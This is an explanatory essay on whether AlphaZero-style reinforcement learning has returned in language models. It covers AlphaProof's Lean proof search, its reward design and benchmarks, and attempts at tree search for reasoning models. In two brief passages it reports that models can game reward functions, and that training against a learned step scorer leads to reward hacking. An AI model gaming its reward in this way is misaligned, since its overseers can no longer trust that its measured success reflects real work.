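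Karpathy is sceptical of reinforcement learning as a long-term basis for training language models, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"*. He considers reward functions unreliable, easy to game and poorly suited to teaching intellectual problem solving. Yet in a December 2025 review of the year, which Willison (2025) quotes, he described training on verifiable rewards as the new major stage of training and wrote that models trained this way spontaneously develop strategies that look like reasoning to humans. The two positions are compatible, because a method can dominate current practice and still be a poor long-term basis for training. His January post on move 37 is therefore a poor guide to his overall view.

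Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, was more enthusiastic. His essay *The Second Half* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning finally works, in the sense that it finally generalises. He says a single recipe now handles software engineering, creative writing, olympiad-level mathematics, control of a mouse and keyboard, and long answers to questions. BestHub's summary of the essay, *Why Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, lists Yao's three parts of an agent as the algorithm, the environment and the *prior*, which is what the agent knows before reinforcement learning begins. Yao gives the prior more credit than the algorithm. He also counts reasoning as an action, so an agent can use its knowledge of language to think before it acts on its task.

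If Yao is right, reinforcement learning has succeeded because of pretraining on human data, which AlphaZero was famous for leaving out. In his account, pretraining also explains why the new systems are so much broader than AlphaZero, which needed a separate network for each game. When Patel asked about this limit, Sutton answered that AlphaZero's developers had never aimed for one agent that could play them all.

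Patel ended up between the two camps. In his later reflections on the interview, he argues that imitation and reinforcement learning are complementary, and that Sutton wrongly treats them as mutually exclusive. AlphaGo supports his view, since it used both. Sutton could answer that AlphaZero later beat AlphaGo without imitation.

### Five claims in one

These speakers agree that reinforcement learning matters again, but they mean different things by "return." The claim has five parts that can be tested separately.

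| Part | In AlphaZero | What would count as its return | Who gives it weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards | A win, draw or loss under exact rules | A verifiable end result drives the learning | Silver and Sutton, who accept any grounded signal; Karpathy distrusts reward functions |
| Search | 800 simulations for each move | Lookahead over alternatives gives the policy something better to imitate | Antonoglou |
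| Self-play | An opponent that is always equally strong | The system generates its own challenges, and they get harder as it improves | Silver, for Ineffable Intelligence; Antonoglou |
| Independence from human data | Random parameters and no human games | The system reaches its ability without learning from human text | Sutton most strongly; Yao and Karpathy think the human text is essential |
| Discovery beyond human knowledge | Strategies new to human players | The system finds something that no human knew and that experts judge to be correct and valuable | Karpathy in January 2025; Silver and Sutton |

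The earlier program didn't always have all five parts. DeepMind's first Atari agents played without an opponent or tree search, and they earned points throughout the game. AlphaGo had every part except independence from human data. It would therefore be unreasonable to require all five before calling something a return, but finding one part doesn't show that the whole program is back.

The parts also need different kinds of evidence. Technical reports can show whether a developer used search or human text, if they include enough detail. Discovery is harder to establish, because someone has to check that the result is correct and that no one had found it before. A high score on a competition with known answers can't establish discovery.

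The training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero relied almost entirely on one part of the game-playing program, outcome rewards. It did not use tree search or self-play, and it depended on human text. Silver and Sutton still cite the R1 work as an early sign of the era of experience, which makes sense only if learning from results counts for much more than the other parts.

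## How closely does AlphaProof follow AlphaZero?

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs, uses tree search, which DeepSeek could not get to work at scale for R1, and a value function, which GRPO does without. The company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes it as a pretrained language model coupled with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning algorithm. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the full method sixteen months later in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). Hubert had also worked on AlphaZero, and David Silver is the paper's last author.

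### Proof as a one-player game

AlphaProof works in the proof assistant Lean, a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs that a computer can check. A Lean user starts from a statement and applies *tactics*, small programs that each change what remains to be proved. When nothing remains, a small trusted program called the kernel checks the whole proof.

Suppose the task is to show that for any number n there is a prime at least as large as n. The AlphaProof paper gives the example of a tactic that defines p as the smallest factor of n! + 1 other than 1. This leaves two goals, to show that p is prime and that p is at least n. The first holds because the smallest factor of a number, ignoring 1, is always prime. The second holds because a p smaller than n would divide both n! and n! + 1, and so would divide 1, which is impossible.

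Hubert and colleagues treat theorem proving as a game for one player. The state is the list of open goals with the facts available for proving them, and the network reads it as text. An action is a tactic, also written as text. Lean runs the tactic and returns either a new state or an error, so it fills the role of the rules in Go. An attempt ends with a verified proof or when the computing budget runs out. Every tactic earns a reward of −1, so the return from a state is minus the number of steps still needed, and the shortest proof has the highest return.

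A single tactic can complete a large part of a proof. Problem 2 of the 2020 olympiad gives four positive numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d that add up to 1 and asks for a proof that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is less than 1. AlphaProof's proof has two tactics. One uses a standard inequality between averages to show that aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is at most a² + b² + c² + d². The other gives the remaining inequality and some hints to an automatic solver. The proof scores −2 because it has two tactics, however long the solver runs.

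A penalty per tactic therefore rewards packing more into each one. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, saw this in a smaller open prover that they modelled on AlphaProof. As training went on, its proofs used fewer tactics, but each tactic became more elaborate and called solvers more often. Wang and colleagues attribute the shorter proofs partly to better-chosen intermediate results and partly to extra computation inside each tactic.

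### Scoring a split by its hardest part

Unlike a move in Go, a tactic can leave several independent goals that the system must all solve. Hubert and colleagues score such a state by the lowest return among its goals, which belongs to the longest branch of the proof. The more natural choice would be to add up the steps across all the goals.

Suppose one tactic splits a theorem into goals that need 10 and 2 steps, and another splits it into two goals that need 6 steps each. Adding the steps would score both splits −12. The paper's rule scores them −10 and −6, so it favors the even split. The researchers chose this rule to encourage the system to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty.

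A proof is easier to search for when it splits into branches of similar length, because the number of possible continuations multiplies with every step. With two plausible tactics at each step, a 10-step branch would have 1,024 possible sequences and a 2-step branch would have 4, for a total of 1,028. Two 6-step branches would have 64 each, for a total of 128. Real proofs don't branch this neatly, but long branches still take the most searching.

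The rule also has the side effect that extra steps in the easier branch don't lower the score, so splits of 10 + 2 and 10 + 10 both score −10. The system therefore minimises the depth of the proof rather than its total length. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), an open prover that closely follows AlphaProof's search, defines its reward directly as minus the depth of the proof tree.

Two-player games have something similar, since a chess move has to work against the opponent's best reply. But the opponent makes only one reply, and a chess program can concentrate on the likely ones, whereas a prover has to finish every branch.

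### The network and the search

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion. One part reads the Lean state, another (the policy) writes tactics, and a third (the value function) estimates how many steps remain.

AlphaZero's network gives a probability to every possible move. AlphaProof can't do this for tactics, because almost any string of text might be one, so it samples six from its policy when the search reaches a new state. Lean tries them all, and the search discards those that fail and merges those that lead to the same state. Samples can also repeat, which leaves fewer options. This happened at 32% of states in a typical NanoProof run, and Kripner and Straka had to make the sampling more varied.

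The search then chooses among the tactics as AlphaZero chose among moves, by adding a score Q to a bonus for neglected options that grows with the policy's probability P. AlphaZero's Q was an average of results. AlphaProof computes Q for a tactic a in state s from the estimated number of steps:

Q(s, a) = γ^(−V(s, a) − 1), with γ = 0.99

V is the search's estimate of the return, counting tactic a itself. A tactic that finishes the proof has V = −1 and Q = 1. Q is 0.91 if the proof needs ten steps and 0.37 if it needs a hundred. In the splitting example, the split counts as one step, so the uneven split has V = −11 and Q = 0.90, and the even one has V = −7 and Q = 0.94. If the researchers had added up the lengths of the branches, both splits would have had the same Q.

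The policy's probability, P, plays a much smaller part in AlphaProof's search formula than in AlphaZero's. AlphaProof raises P to the power 1/τ, and Hubert and colleagues set τ to 200 in the settings listed in the paper's supplement. Before any rescaling, this turns probabilities of 0.50 and 0.005 for two tactics into 0.997 and 0.974. In Go, a prior a hundred times higher gave a move a bonus a hundred times higher. In AlphaProof that gap nearly disappears, so the policy guides the search mainly through which tactics it samples.

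Because all six sampled tactics may be bad, AlphaProof samples six more at states that the search visits often. With the published settings, it samples the second batch after about 2,150 visits and the third after about 6,800. Its training attempts start with a budget of only 250 simulations, which is too few for a second batch, so a short attempt can fail because the right first tactic was not among the first six.

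When a tactic splits the problem into several goals, the search picks a goal instead of a tactic. It replaces Q with 1 − Q, so it favours the unproved goal that looks hardest. This makes sense because work on the easy goals is wasted if the hard one is impossible to prove.

Unlike AlphaZero, which can't take back a move, AlphaProof never commits to a tactic. It builds a single tree from the original statement, can return to any earlier state, and stops when it has a complete proof or has used up its budget. Hubert and colleagues point out that this is possible because no opponent is waiting for a move and Lean simulates the consequences of every tactic perfectly.

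### What the network learned before it searched

AlphaZero started with random parameters. AlphaProof's network first read about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, roughly fifty times over. It then learned to imitate human Lean users from about 300,000 pairs of a state and the tactic that a person applied to it. These came from Mathlib, Lean's community-written library of mathematics. The same proofs gave the value function its first estimates of how many steps a goal needs. This stage took only about 10 TPU days. (A TPU, or tensor processing unit, is Google's specialised chip, and a TPU day is one chip running for a day.)

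Kripner and Straka explain that supervised training has to come before reinforcement learning because writing valid and varied tactics is hard. Most strings of text are not valid tactics, so a random network, unlike a random Go player, would hardly ever reach a result to learn from.

AlphaProof also needed theorems to practise on. People have written many orders of magnitude more problems in ordinary language than in Lean, so the researchers built a system for *auto-formalization*, the machine translation of mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language such as Lean. They began with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand, and about 50 of these had written explanations of the reasoning. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large language model, used these examples to write explanations for the rest, which gave about 7,000 training examples.

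They then improved the translator with a method much like STaR. The model repeatedly translated problems that experts had already translated, and a version of AlphaProof with limited compute tried to prove that the model's translation was equivalent to the expert's. If the proof succeeded, they added the model's reasoning to the training set, which grew to about 70,000 examples. With one attempt per problem, the finished translator got 60% of 50 representative olympiad problems right. Its accuracy was highest in algebra, at 81.3%, and lowest in combinatorics, at 33.3%.

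The translator produced about 80 million Lean statements from about a million human problems, because the researchers took several translations of each problem and repeated the process as the translator improved. Many of the translations must be wrong, but a mistranslated statement is still a precise claim that the system can try to prove or disprove. Translation took about 100,000 TPU days over the course of the project, more than the main reinforcement learning run that followed.

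### The main training run

The main run used about 80,000 TPU days, or 4,000 chips for 20 days. A program called the *matchmaker* assigns the theorems and randomly decides whether the system should try to prove each statement or its negation, so the system can also succeed on a false statement by proving its negation.

The matchmaker gives priority to theorems that the system can solve some of the time. A theorem has full priority if it has had fewer than eight attempts or has a mixed record. Its priority falls to a tenth if the system has never solved it after eight attempts, and to a thousandth after twelve proofs in a row. The matchmaker drops statements that the system has disproved. Difficult theorems also get more computing time. The budget starts at 250 simulations and grows by 17% with each recent failure, reaching nearly 900 after eight failures, with a cap of 16,000.

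In self-play, an opponent of equal strength keeps the difficulty at the right level without any records. AlphaProof has to estimate from past attempts which theorems are at the right level. Its estimate can be out of date for a theorem that was once too hard but that it could now prove, which is presumably why unsolved theorems keep a tenth of their priority.

When AlphaProof finds a proof or a disproof, each step becomes a training example. The policy learns to predict the tactic that worked in each state, and the value function learns to predict how many steps the hardest remaining branch took. A tenth of the training examples still come from the human proofs in Mathlib. AlphaProof does not train on its failed attempts, and the matchmaker uses them only to set priorities and budgets.

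Wang and colleagues call this type of training expert iteration, with the search as the expert and the network as the apprentice. AlphaZero follows the same pattern, but its network trains on far more detailed targets, which cover every legal move regardless of who won the game. AlphaProof's network learns only the tactics in finished proofs. Its method is close to STaR, except that a search produces the answers.

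The search does improve these examples in one way. A finished Lean proof contains only the branch that worked, so AlphaProof's network never learns to imitate the dead ends, whereas R1's training rewards a false start along with the step that corrected it.

AlphaProof's value function trains on less complete data than AlphaZero's, which learns from as many losing positions as winning ones. AlphaProof's learns only from goals that the system proved, so it learns how long proofs are when they exist. Its training data includes no goals marked as impossible, although a bad tactic can easily create one.

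The training still worked well. AlphaProof could prove or disprove a steadily growing share of the 80 million statements, and its results on held-out problems improved along with it. Like AlphaGo Zero's network, its network also came to need less search. By the end of the run it solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, a rate earlier versions could not match even with far more.

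### Training on a single problem

If even a long search fails to prove a theorem, AlphaProof can focus its training on that theorem. Hubert and colleagues call this *test-time reinforcement learning*. Gemini writes variants of the problem, guided by 791 examples that each pair a problem with a variant. The new variants include special cases, generalisations, possible intermediate steps and analogous problems. The most promising ones become starting points for more, over as many as fifteen rounds. Other programs make small, systematic changes to the assumptions and the goal. This process produces hundreds of thousands of valid Lean statements related to the theorem.

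A copy of the trained network then goes through the same kind of reinforcement learning, with these variants in place of the 80 million general statements. It attempts both the variants and the original problem and learns from every success, and training stops once it proves the original. The researchers compare this to the mathematician George Pólya's advice to work towards a difficult problem by solving related, often simpler ones.

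AlphaZero did not do this in its matches, where its network stayed fixed and only the search adapted to the position. But the idea has roots in game research, and Hubert and colleagues cite Silver's 2009 doctoral thesis on computer Go as one forerunner.

### Benchmarks

The researchers tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems that experts wrote in Lean. MiniF2F contains high-school competition problems, formal-imo contains 258 past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and the PutnamBench test set contains 189 problems from an American undergraduate competition.

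| Computing time per problem | miniF2F (test) | formal-imo | PutnamBench (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best PutnamBench score from an earlier prover with published proofs was 5.3%. Provers built on large language models have since caught up on miniF2F, where Kripner and Straka quote 99.6% for one of them.

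More compute improves results at every stage, but each further gain requires much more of it. On formal-imo, going from 2 minutes to 12 hours uses 360 times as much compute and adds 10.5 points. The first 50 TPU days of test-time training, a hundredfold increase, add another 10.2 points, and the next 450 add only 4.4. At 500 TPU days per problem, the whole formal-imo test would take about 129,000 TPU days, more than the main training run.

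The table doesn't show how much of the gain from test-time training comes from learning rather than from the extra computing. The longest plain search got 12 TPU hours, a hundredth of the smallest budget for test-time training, which was 50 TPU days. A plain search with that budget might have closed some of the gap.

With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the number theory problems in formal-imo and 72.6% of the algebra problems, but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics, so AlphaProof may have had worse practice material there. Combinatorics problems may instead, or in addition, be harder to express and reason about in Lean. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

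All of these problems come from past competitions, so some solutions may have been in the network's pretraining text. The researchers removed all Lean code from that text, and they removed from the translated set any problems too similar to the test problems. They acknowledge that ordinary-language discussions of old problems may have remained. The 2024 olympiad was a cleaner test because its problems were new.

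### The 2024 olympiad

Hubert and colleagues froze AlphaProof's settings and stopped its main training before the organisers released the problems. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, worked on the geometry problem.

AlphaProof solved two algebra problems, P1 and P6, and a number theory problem, P2, with two to three days of test-time training for each. P6 was the hardest problem of the competition, and only five human contestants solved it. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, P4, in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, P3 and P5. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions by the official rules and gave all four full points. The total was 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. Gowers called one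 of the constructions "well beyond what I thought was state of the art".

The medal comparison favors the system in some respects. Contestants work in two sessions of four and a half hours, so two to three days for one problem would have been far outside the rules. Experts also translated the problems into Lean, which removed a step for the system. The olympiad judges had agreed to this, since contestants get the problems in their own languages too, but Lean is much further from English than French is. P5 was so hard to express in Lean that the experts' first attempts failed for a whole day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly translated P1, P2 and P6, the three problems AlphaProof solved, so human translation may not have made the difference for those.

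AlphaProof also didn't find the answers itself. Some olympiad problems ask for an answer and a proof that it is right, for instance to find all functions with a certain property. Google said in its 2024 announcement that AlphaProof had determined the answers and proved them. According to the later paper, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python programs, proposed 500 candidates for each such problem, and these always included the correct answer. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for P1 and 98% for P2, but only 7% for P6, the hardest problem.

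The result was still a large advance, since earlier systems could typically solve only a few of the easiest olympiad problems. By the following year, language models that wrote proofs in ordinary language had reached gold-medal level.

### What came from AlphaZero and what did not

AlphaProof also descends from research on theorem proving. In 2016, a system called Holophrasm used a neural network to search for proofs in a tree that separated choices of tactic from sets of goals that all needed proving. OpenAI's GPT-f, from 2020, used a language model to propose proof steps. A later OpenAI model, trained in Lean by expert iteration, proved 36.6% of the miniF2F benchmark. HyperTree Proof Search, which researchers at Meta published in 2022, adapted Monte Carlo tree search to proofs with several goals and reached 41.0%. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*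 (2026), researchers first tried to automate proofs in Lean by combining reinforcement learning with tree search.

Several of AlphaProof's features that resemble AlphaZero's were already in use in this field. AlphaProof's clearest additions were its scale, the 80 million translated statements, and test-time training on variants.

| | AlphaZero | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random parameters | Human text, then human proofs |
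| Options at each step | Every legal move | A few sampled tactics |
| What the value function estimates | The result of the game | The number of steps left |
| Lookahead | 800 simulations, then a move it can't take back | One search for the whole proof |
| What the policy imitates | The search's preferences among all moves | The tactics in finished proofs |
| Unsuccessful attempts | Lost games train the network too | Discarded |
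| Source of the challenge | A copy of itself | Human problems, translated and chosen by the matchmaker |

AlphaProof still shares the core of AlphaZero's method. A network with a policy and a value function guides a search, an exact checker confirms the results, and the network learns from what the search finds. For someone like Antonoglou, who sees this cycle as the part worth carrying over, AlphaProof is clearly a return to the earlier program.

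AlphaProof discards failed attempts because a failed search for a proof is inconclusive. A lost game of Go is a definite result, but when AlphaProof runs out of time, nobody knows whether the statement was false, the proof was too long, or the right tactic never came up. The system can't tell which of its steps, if any, were mistakes. Letting it also succeed by disproving the statement reduces the number of wasted attempts but doesn't eliminate them.

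AlphaProof uses human knowledge at every stage, including the million original problems and the Mathlib theorems that its tactics use. DeepMind released neither AlphaProof's training data nor code that others can run, but independent researchers have since rebuilt the method on a smaller scale. NanoProof and REAP both start with pretraining and human proofs, then use reinforcement learning with search. NanoProof used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute and solved 50.8% of miniF2F within 16 attempts per problem. REAP, which started from an existing language model with 1.7 billion parameters, solved 79.9% within 32 attempts. These results suggest that the method works without DeepMind's resources, but neither project tested whether it works without human proofs.

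Hubert and colleagues give a reason why mathematics can't simply copy AlphaZero's self-play. Every game of chess begins from the same position, and play from there can reach every other position that matters. Mathematics has no such starting position, so someone has to supply the statements. AlphaProof's statements came from a million problems that people had written.

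## Has tree search come back?

AlphaProof's search depends on Lean to run every step it tries. A language model reasoning in English has no comparable tool. It can write any continuation, and a false step reads much like a true one. Researchers have still tried to search through such text, and the results depend a good deal on whether they use the search to answer a question or to train the model.

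### What counts as a move?

A Go player has at most 362 moves to choose from. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more, and a long answer contains thousands of tokens. With AlphaZero's 800 simulations per move, a search could not try most of the options for a single token even once. Many of those choices, such as the one between "so" and "therefore", would not matter anyway.

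Researchers therefore usually search over larger units. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, typically treats one sentence of the chain of thought as a step. This makes the tree much shallower, but there is no longer a fixed list of moves. Sampling avoids the need for one, as it did for AlphaProof's tactics, but AlphaProof could also discard invalid tactics and merge equivalent ones. In English, no rule rejects a false sentence, and two sentences with the same meaning produce different states because the state is the whole text so far.

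Tree search depends on visit counts, which are distorted when a model rewords the same idea. *AlphaGo, Search, and Automated AI Research*, a viewer's notes on a conversation between Dwarkesh Patel and Eric Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo from scratch, explains that a Go search can visit the same move 50 times, but a model that writes a paragraph at each step will almost never write the same paragraph twice. The visit counts are then a poor measure of how thoroughly the search has explored an idea.

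Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, work through a case from a real search. Branch A solves a problem by substitution, and the search has visited it eight times. Branch B is the same substitution in other words, branch C uses a different method, and each has one visit. A common search rule adds this bonus to a branch's average result:

c · √(log(N + 1) / n)

N is the number of visits to the parent and n the number to the branch. If these are the only branches, N is 10, so A's bonus is 0.55c and B and C both get 1.55c. The old idea in new words therefore gets the same bonus as the new idea. Zhang and colleagues prove that if every poor idea comes in m wordings, a search that counts the wordings separately eventually loses m times as much reward to poor ideas as one that counts them together.

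### What DeepSeek tried

DeepSeek ran into these difficulties when it tried tree search while developing R1. *DeepSeek-R1* lists the attempt among those that failed. The researchers prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps, which gave the search points to branch from. They then used Monte Carlo tree search, guided by a pretrained value model, to look for answers to a collection of questions. They trained both the policy and the value model on the answers it found and repeated the process, which in principle is AlphaZero's loop.

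They gave two reasons why it failed to scale. First, there were so many possible continuations that they had to cap the branches at each step, and the search could then get stuck among mediocre options. Second, the value model guides every step of the search, so its errors affect everything the search finds, and they found it hard to train one that was fine-grained enough. They attributed AlphaGo's success to a value model that kept improving, which they could not reproduce for text.

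DeepSeek also gave up on *process reward models*, networks that score each step of an answer instead of only the result, for three reasons. It is hard to say where one step of general reasoning ends and the next begins. It is also hard to judge whether a step is right, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too slow to produce in bulk. Finally, training against a learned scorer leads to reward hacking, so the developers have to keep retraining the scorer. The researchers still thought such models useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but not worth the extra work in large-scale reinforcement learning.

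The section gives no scores, model sizes or search budgets for the failed runs, so it doesn't show how close they came to working. The researchers warned that their failure does not prove the approaches unworkable. They also reported that tree search improves answers when a pretrained value model guides it. But they could not use the search to keep improving the model, which was the purpose of AlphaZero's search.

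### Searching for answers and searching for training

The best-known positive result, *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the same month as R1. It trains two small language models, a policy and a process reward model that guides the policy's search. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, every step consists of an explanation in English and a piece of Python code, which the system runs. Running the code provides a little of the checking that Lean does for AlphaProof. It exposes a calculation that fails, but not a correct calculation of the wrong quantity.

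Guan and colleagues trained both models over four rounds on 747,000 problems, for which the searches produced millions of solutions. With search, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.0% on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, against 58.8% for the model they started from. Its score was 4.5 points higher than that of o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1. It also solved 8 of 15 problems on the AIME.

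These scores combine the effects of training and of search during the test. In the comparison table of *R^3* (2026), a paper on reward design, the same model scores 78.4% on MATH and 26.7% on the 2024 AIME with single attempts and no search. Training would then account for the rise from 58.8% to 78.4% on MATH, and search for the remaining 11.6 points. On the AIME, search would have doubled the score. This split is approximate because the test sets may not match exactly. The same table gives 79.8% on MATH for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the ordinary tuned version of the starting model. Without search, rStar-Math's policy was therefore no better on MATH than a conventionally trained model, although it scored twice as high on the AIME (26.7% against 13.3%).

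A later model in the rStar line, *rStar2-Agent* (2025), reached 80.6% on the 2024 AIME with single attempts. Its developers credit training with a variant of GRPO in an environment where the model can run code, along with better infrastructure and an efficient training recipe. At 14 billion parameters, it is twice the size of rStar-Math's model, so comparing the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the search. Still, this line of work began with tree search and got its better result from rewarding whole answers.

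*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) puts tree search inside verifiable-reward training and uses no learned value model. The model proposes several next steps at a time and continues until it reaches an answer or the depth limit. The checker scores each finished answer +1 or −1, and the search passes the score back along the path, giving more weight to steps near the end. If every answer is wrong, the search uses the path on which the model was most confident, because the model can learn most from a confident mistake. The next expansion starts from the most promising unfinished branch anywhere in the tree.

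Searching on every question would take too much compute, so Wu and colleagues search only on hard ones, typically those the model gets wrong in all four of its attempts. This is a sensible place to use search, since GRPO learns nothing from such questions. When a search finds a correct solution, the system stores it and reuses it in later rounds. The resulting model, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 62.95% on a set of mathematics benchmarks, and its training took 5.7 times fewer GPU hours than prolonged training without search.

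Zhang and colleagues separate the two uses of search most clearly, with two models of 7 and 4 billion parameters that can run code as they reason. They also tried a remedy for the counting problem. Each time the search passes through a piece of reasoning, it pairs the model's internal representation of the text with a new random string of +1s and −1s, and a small added layer learns to predict the string. After n visits, the best prediction is the average of the n random strings. The average square of its entries is about 1/n, so the count can be estimated from the size of the prediction. A reworded idea has a similar representation to the original, so part of the original's count carries over to it.

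The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics competitions. Plain training here means DAPO, a refinement of GRPO.

| Training | Answering | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond fine-tuning | Single attempts | 10.0% | 30.5% |
| None beyond fine-tuning | Tree search | 12.4% | 27.4% |
| Plain | Single attempts | 21.6% | 52.0% |
| Plain | Tree search | 27.5% | 59.7% |
| With tree search | Single attempts | 22.3% | 53.3% |
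| With tree search | Tree search | 27.8% | 62.1% |
| With learned counts | Single attempts | 24.3% | 54.0% |
| With learned counts | Search with learned counts | 32.8% | 66.5% |

Using tree search while answering added about 6 points to the first plainly trained model's score and 8 to the second's. Using it during training added only about 1 point to the models' scores without search. The learned counts raised that gain to 2 to 3 points, but other exploration methods that use no tree came within half a point of that. By contrast, training with search made AlphaGo Zero's network play strongly without any lookahead.

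Search also needs a good model to start from. Before reinforcement learning, search lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 3 points. One likely reason is how it scores answers. With no answer key during a test, it groups the finished answers, scores the most common one +1 and the rest −1, and steers towards that answer. If the most common answer is usually wrong, this lowers accuracy.

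The main results don't include a plain majority vote with the same computing budget, although voting alone can be very effective. DeepSeek raised R1's score on the 2024 AIME from 79.8% to 86.7% by sampling many answers and taking the most common one. Some of the gain from tree search may come from the vote, and the published comparison doesn't show how much. The models are also small, so the results are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

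### Is a long chain of thought already a search?

Many researchers would reply that tree search was never the essential part. Noam Brown, who helped build the poker bot Libratus and joined OpenAI in 2023, says that letting a poker bot think for about 20 seconds per hand improved its play as much as making its model 100,000 times larger. On this view, the lesson of the game-playing program is to use more computation when making a decision, and a long chain of thought is how a language model does that.

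In *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025) define reasoning as guided search and look for the simplest way to train a model to do it. They optionally fine-tune the model on examples of careful reasoning, then train it using PPO with two rewards. One comes from a checker for the correct answer, and a smaller one rewards exploration whether or not the answer is right. In its simplest form, the exploration reward increases with the number of steps the model writes. They named the method partly after AlphaZero's self-play, though it involves no opponent.

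An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way worked on a geometry problem about a rectangle with one side of length 100. At step 27 it concluded that x² = 0. It noted that a rectangle can't have zero area, went back to step 20, found two contradictory expressions there, and eventually reached the correct answer, 141. This is recognisably backtracking, done without a tree, a value function or any prompt from outside the text.

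It also seems to be a better use of computation than independent attempts. With the same number of tokens, the original model with majority voting scored 61.8% on 500 MATH problems, while the trained model scored 73.4%. DeepSeek found something similar with GPT-4o, which produces no long chain of thought. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised its AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Independent attempts can't build on one another, so voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes in most of them.

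Outcome rewards alone produce this behaviour in some models but not others. When Ye and colleagues removed the exploration reward, backtracking and checking appeared in only one of their models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and only in mathematics. R1-Zero, which is about a hundred times larger, developed these behaviours with rewards only for correctness and format. Ye and colleagues point out that pretraining text already contains such behaviours, though less often than straightforward step-by-step reasoning.

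A single chain of reasoning is also a narrow search. DeepSeek reports that R1 sometimes gets trapped in a wrong line of reasoning. R1 solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME problems on an average attempt, and 90.0% of them at least once in 64 attempts. About a tenth of the problems were therefore within the model's reach but missed by a typical attempt. DeepSeek suggests voting or tree search as a complement.

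The larger difference from AlphaZero is in what the network learns afterwards. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question. Four begin with idea X, three of them correct, and four begin with idea Y, all wrong. The average reward is 3/8 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. The wrong answer that began with X gets −0.77 on every token, including its good opening. The three correct answers outweigh it, so training still favours X, but the signal is noisy.

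The kind of tree that Zhang and colleagues use for training handles this more precisely because it gives each step its own credit. Idea X is a single branch with an average result of 0.75, so its advantage is 0.75 − 0.375, or +0.375, and only the later step where the failed answer went wrong gets −0.375. This is an improvement, but training still only strengthens or weakens steps that the model wrote, whereas AlphaZero's visit counts also set a target for the moves it had not played.

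The closest equivalent for chains of thought is to have one model imitate another. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's reasoning and got 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, while a model of the same size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead got 47.0%. A model can therefore learn a great deal from another model's long chains of thought. But unlike AlphaZero's method, this one requires a stronger model to exist already.

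### Formal proof without the tree

Formal proof ought to be the best case for step-by-step search, because Lean removes the problems of ordinary language. DeepSeek's objections to rewarding individual steps also don't apply. Each step is a tactic, a well-defined unit that Lean checks exactly, so there is no learned reward model for the prover to exploit.

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses Lean's feedback on individual tactics without building a tree. The model writes a whole proof, and Lean marks the first tactic that fails. In a failed proof, the tactics before the error get one score, and everything from the error onwards gets another. These scores are added to GRPO's reward for the whole proof, so sound early steps needn't receive the same penalty as the mistake that followed. But Lean can only confirm that a tactic is valid,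 and a valid tactic may not help complete the proof.

The gains are modest. With 64 attempts per problem, the method raised the score of STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter prover, from 56.7% to 59.2% on miniF2F, the high-school benchmark. On ProofNet, a harder set of university-level theorems, the score hardly moved, from 19.1% to 19.0%.

Kim and Yun also list results for similar-sized provers that use search. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 solved 48.8% of miniF2F by writing 64 whole proofs per problem, and 55.0% with tree search and a budget of 3,200. On ProofNet, search raised its score from 17.4% to 21.5%, higher than that of any whole-proof prover in the comparison. Search helped the same model, most usefully on the harder theorems, but it had a much larger nominal budget, and a search expansion and a whole proof are different amounts of work. On miniF2F, the advantage disappeared against a better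 whole-proof model. InternLM2.5-StepProver used up to 76,800 search expansions per problem to reach 58.5%, slightly less than the 59.2% that Kim and Yun got from 64 whole proofs.

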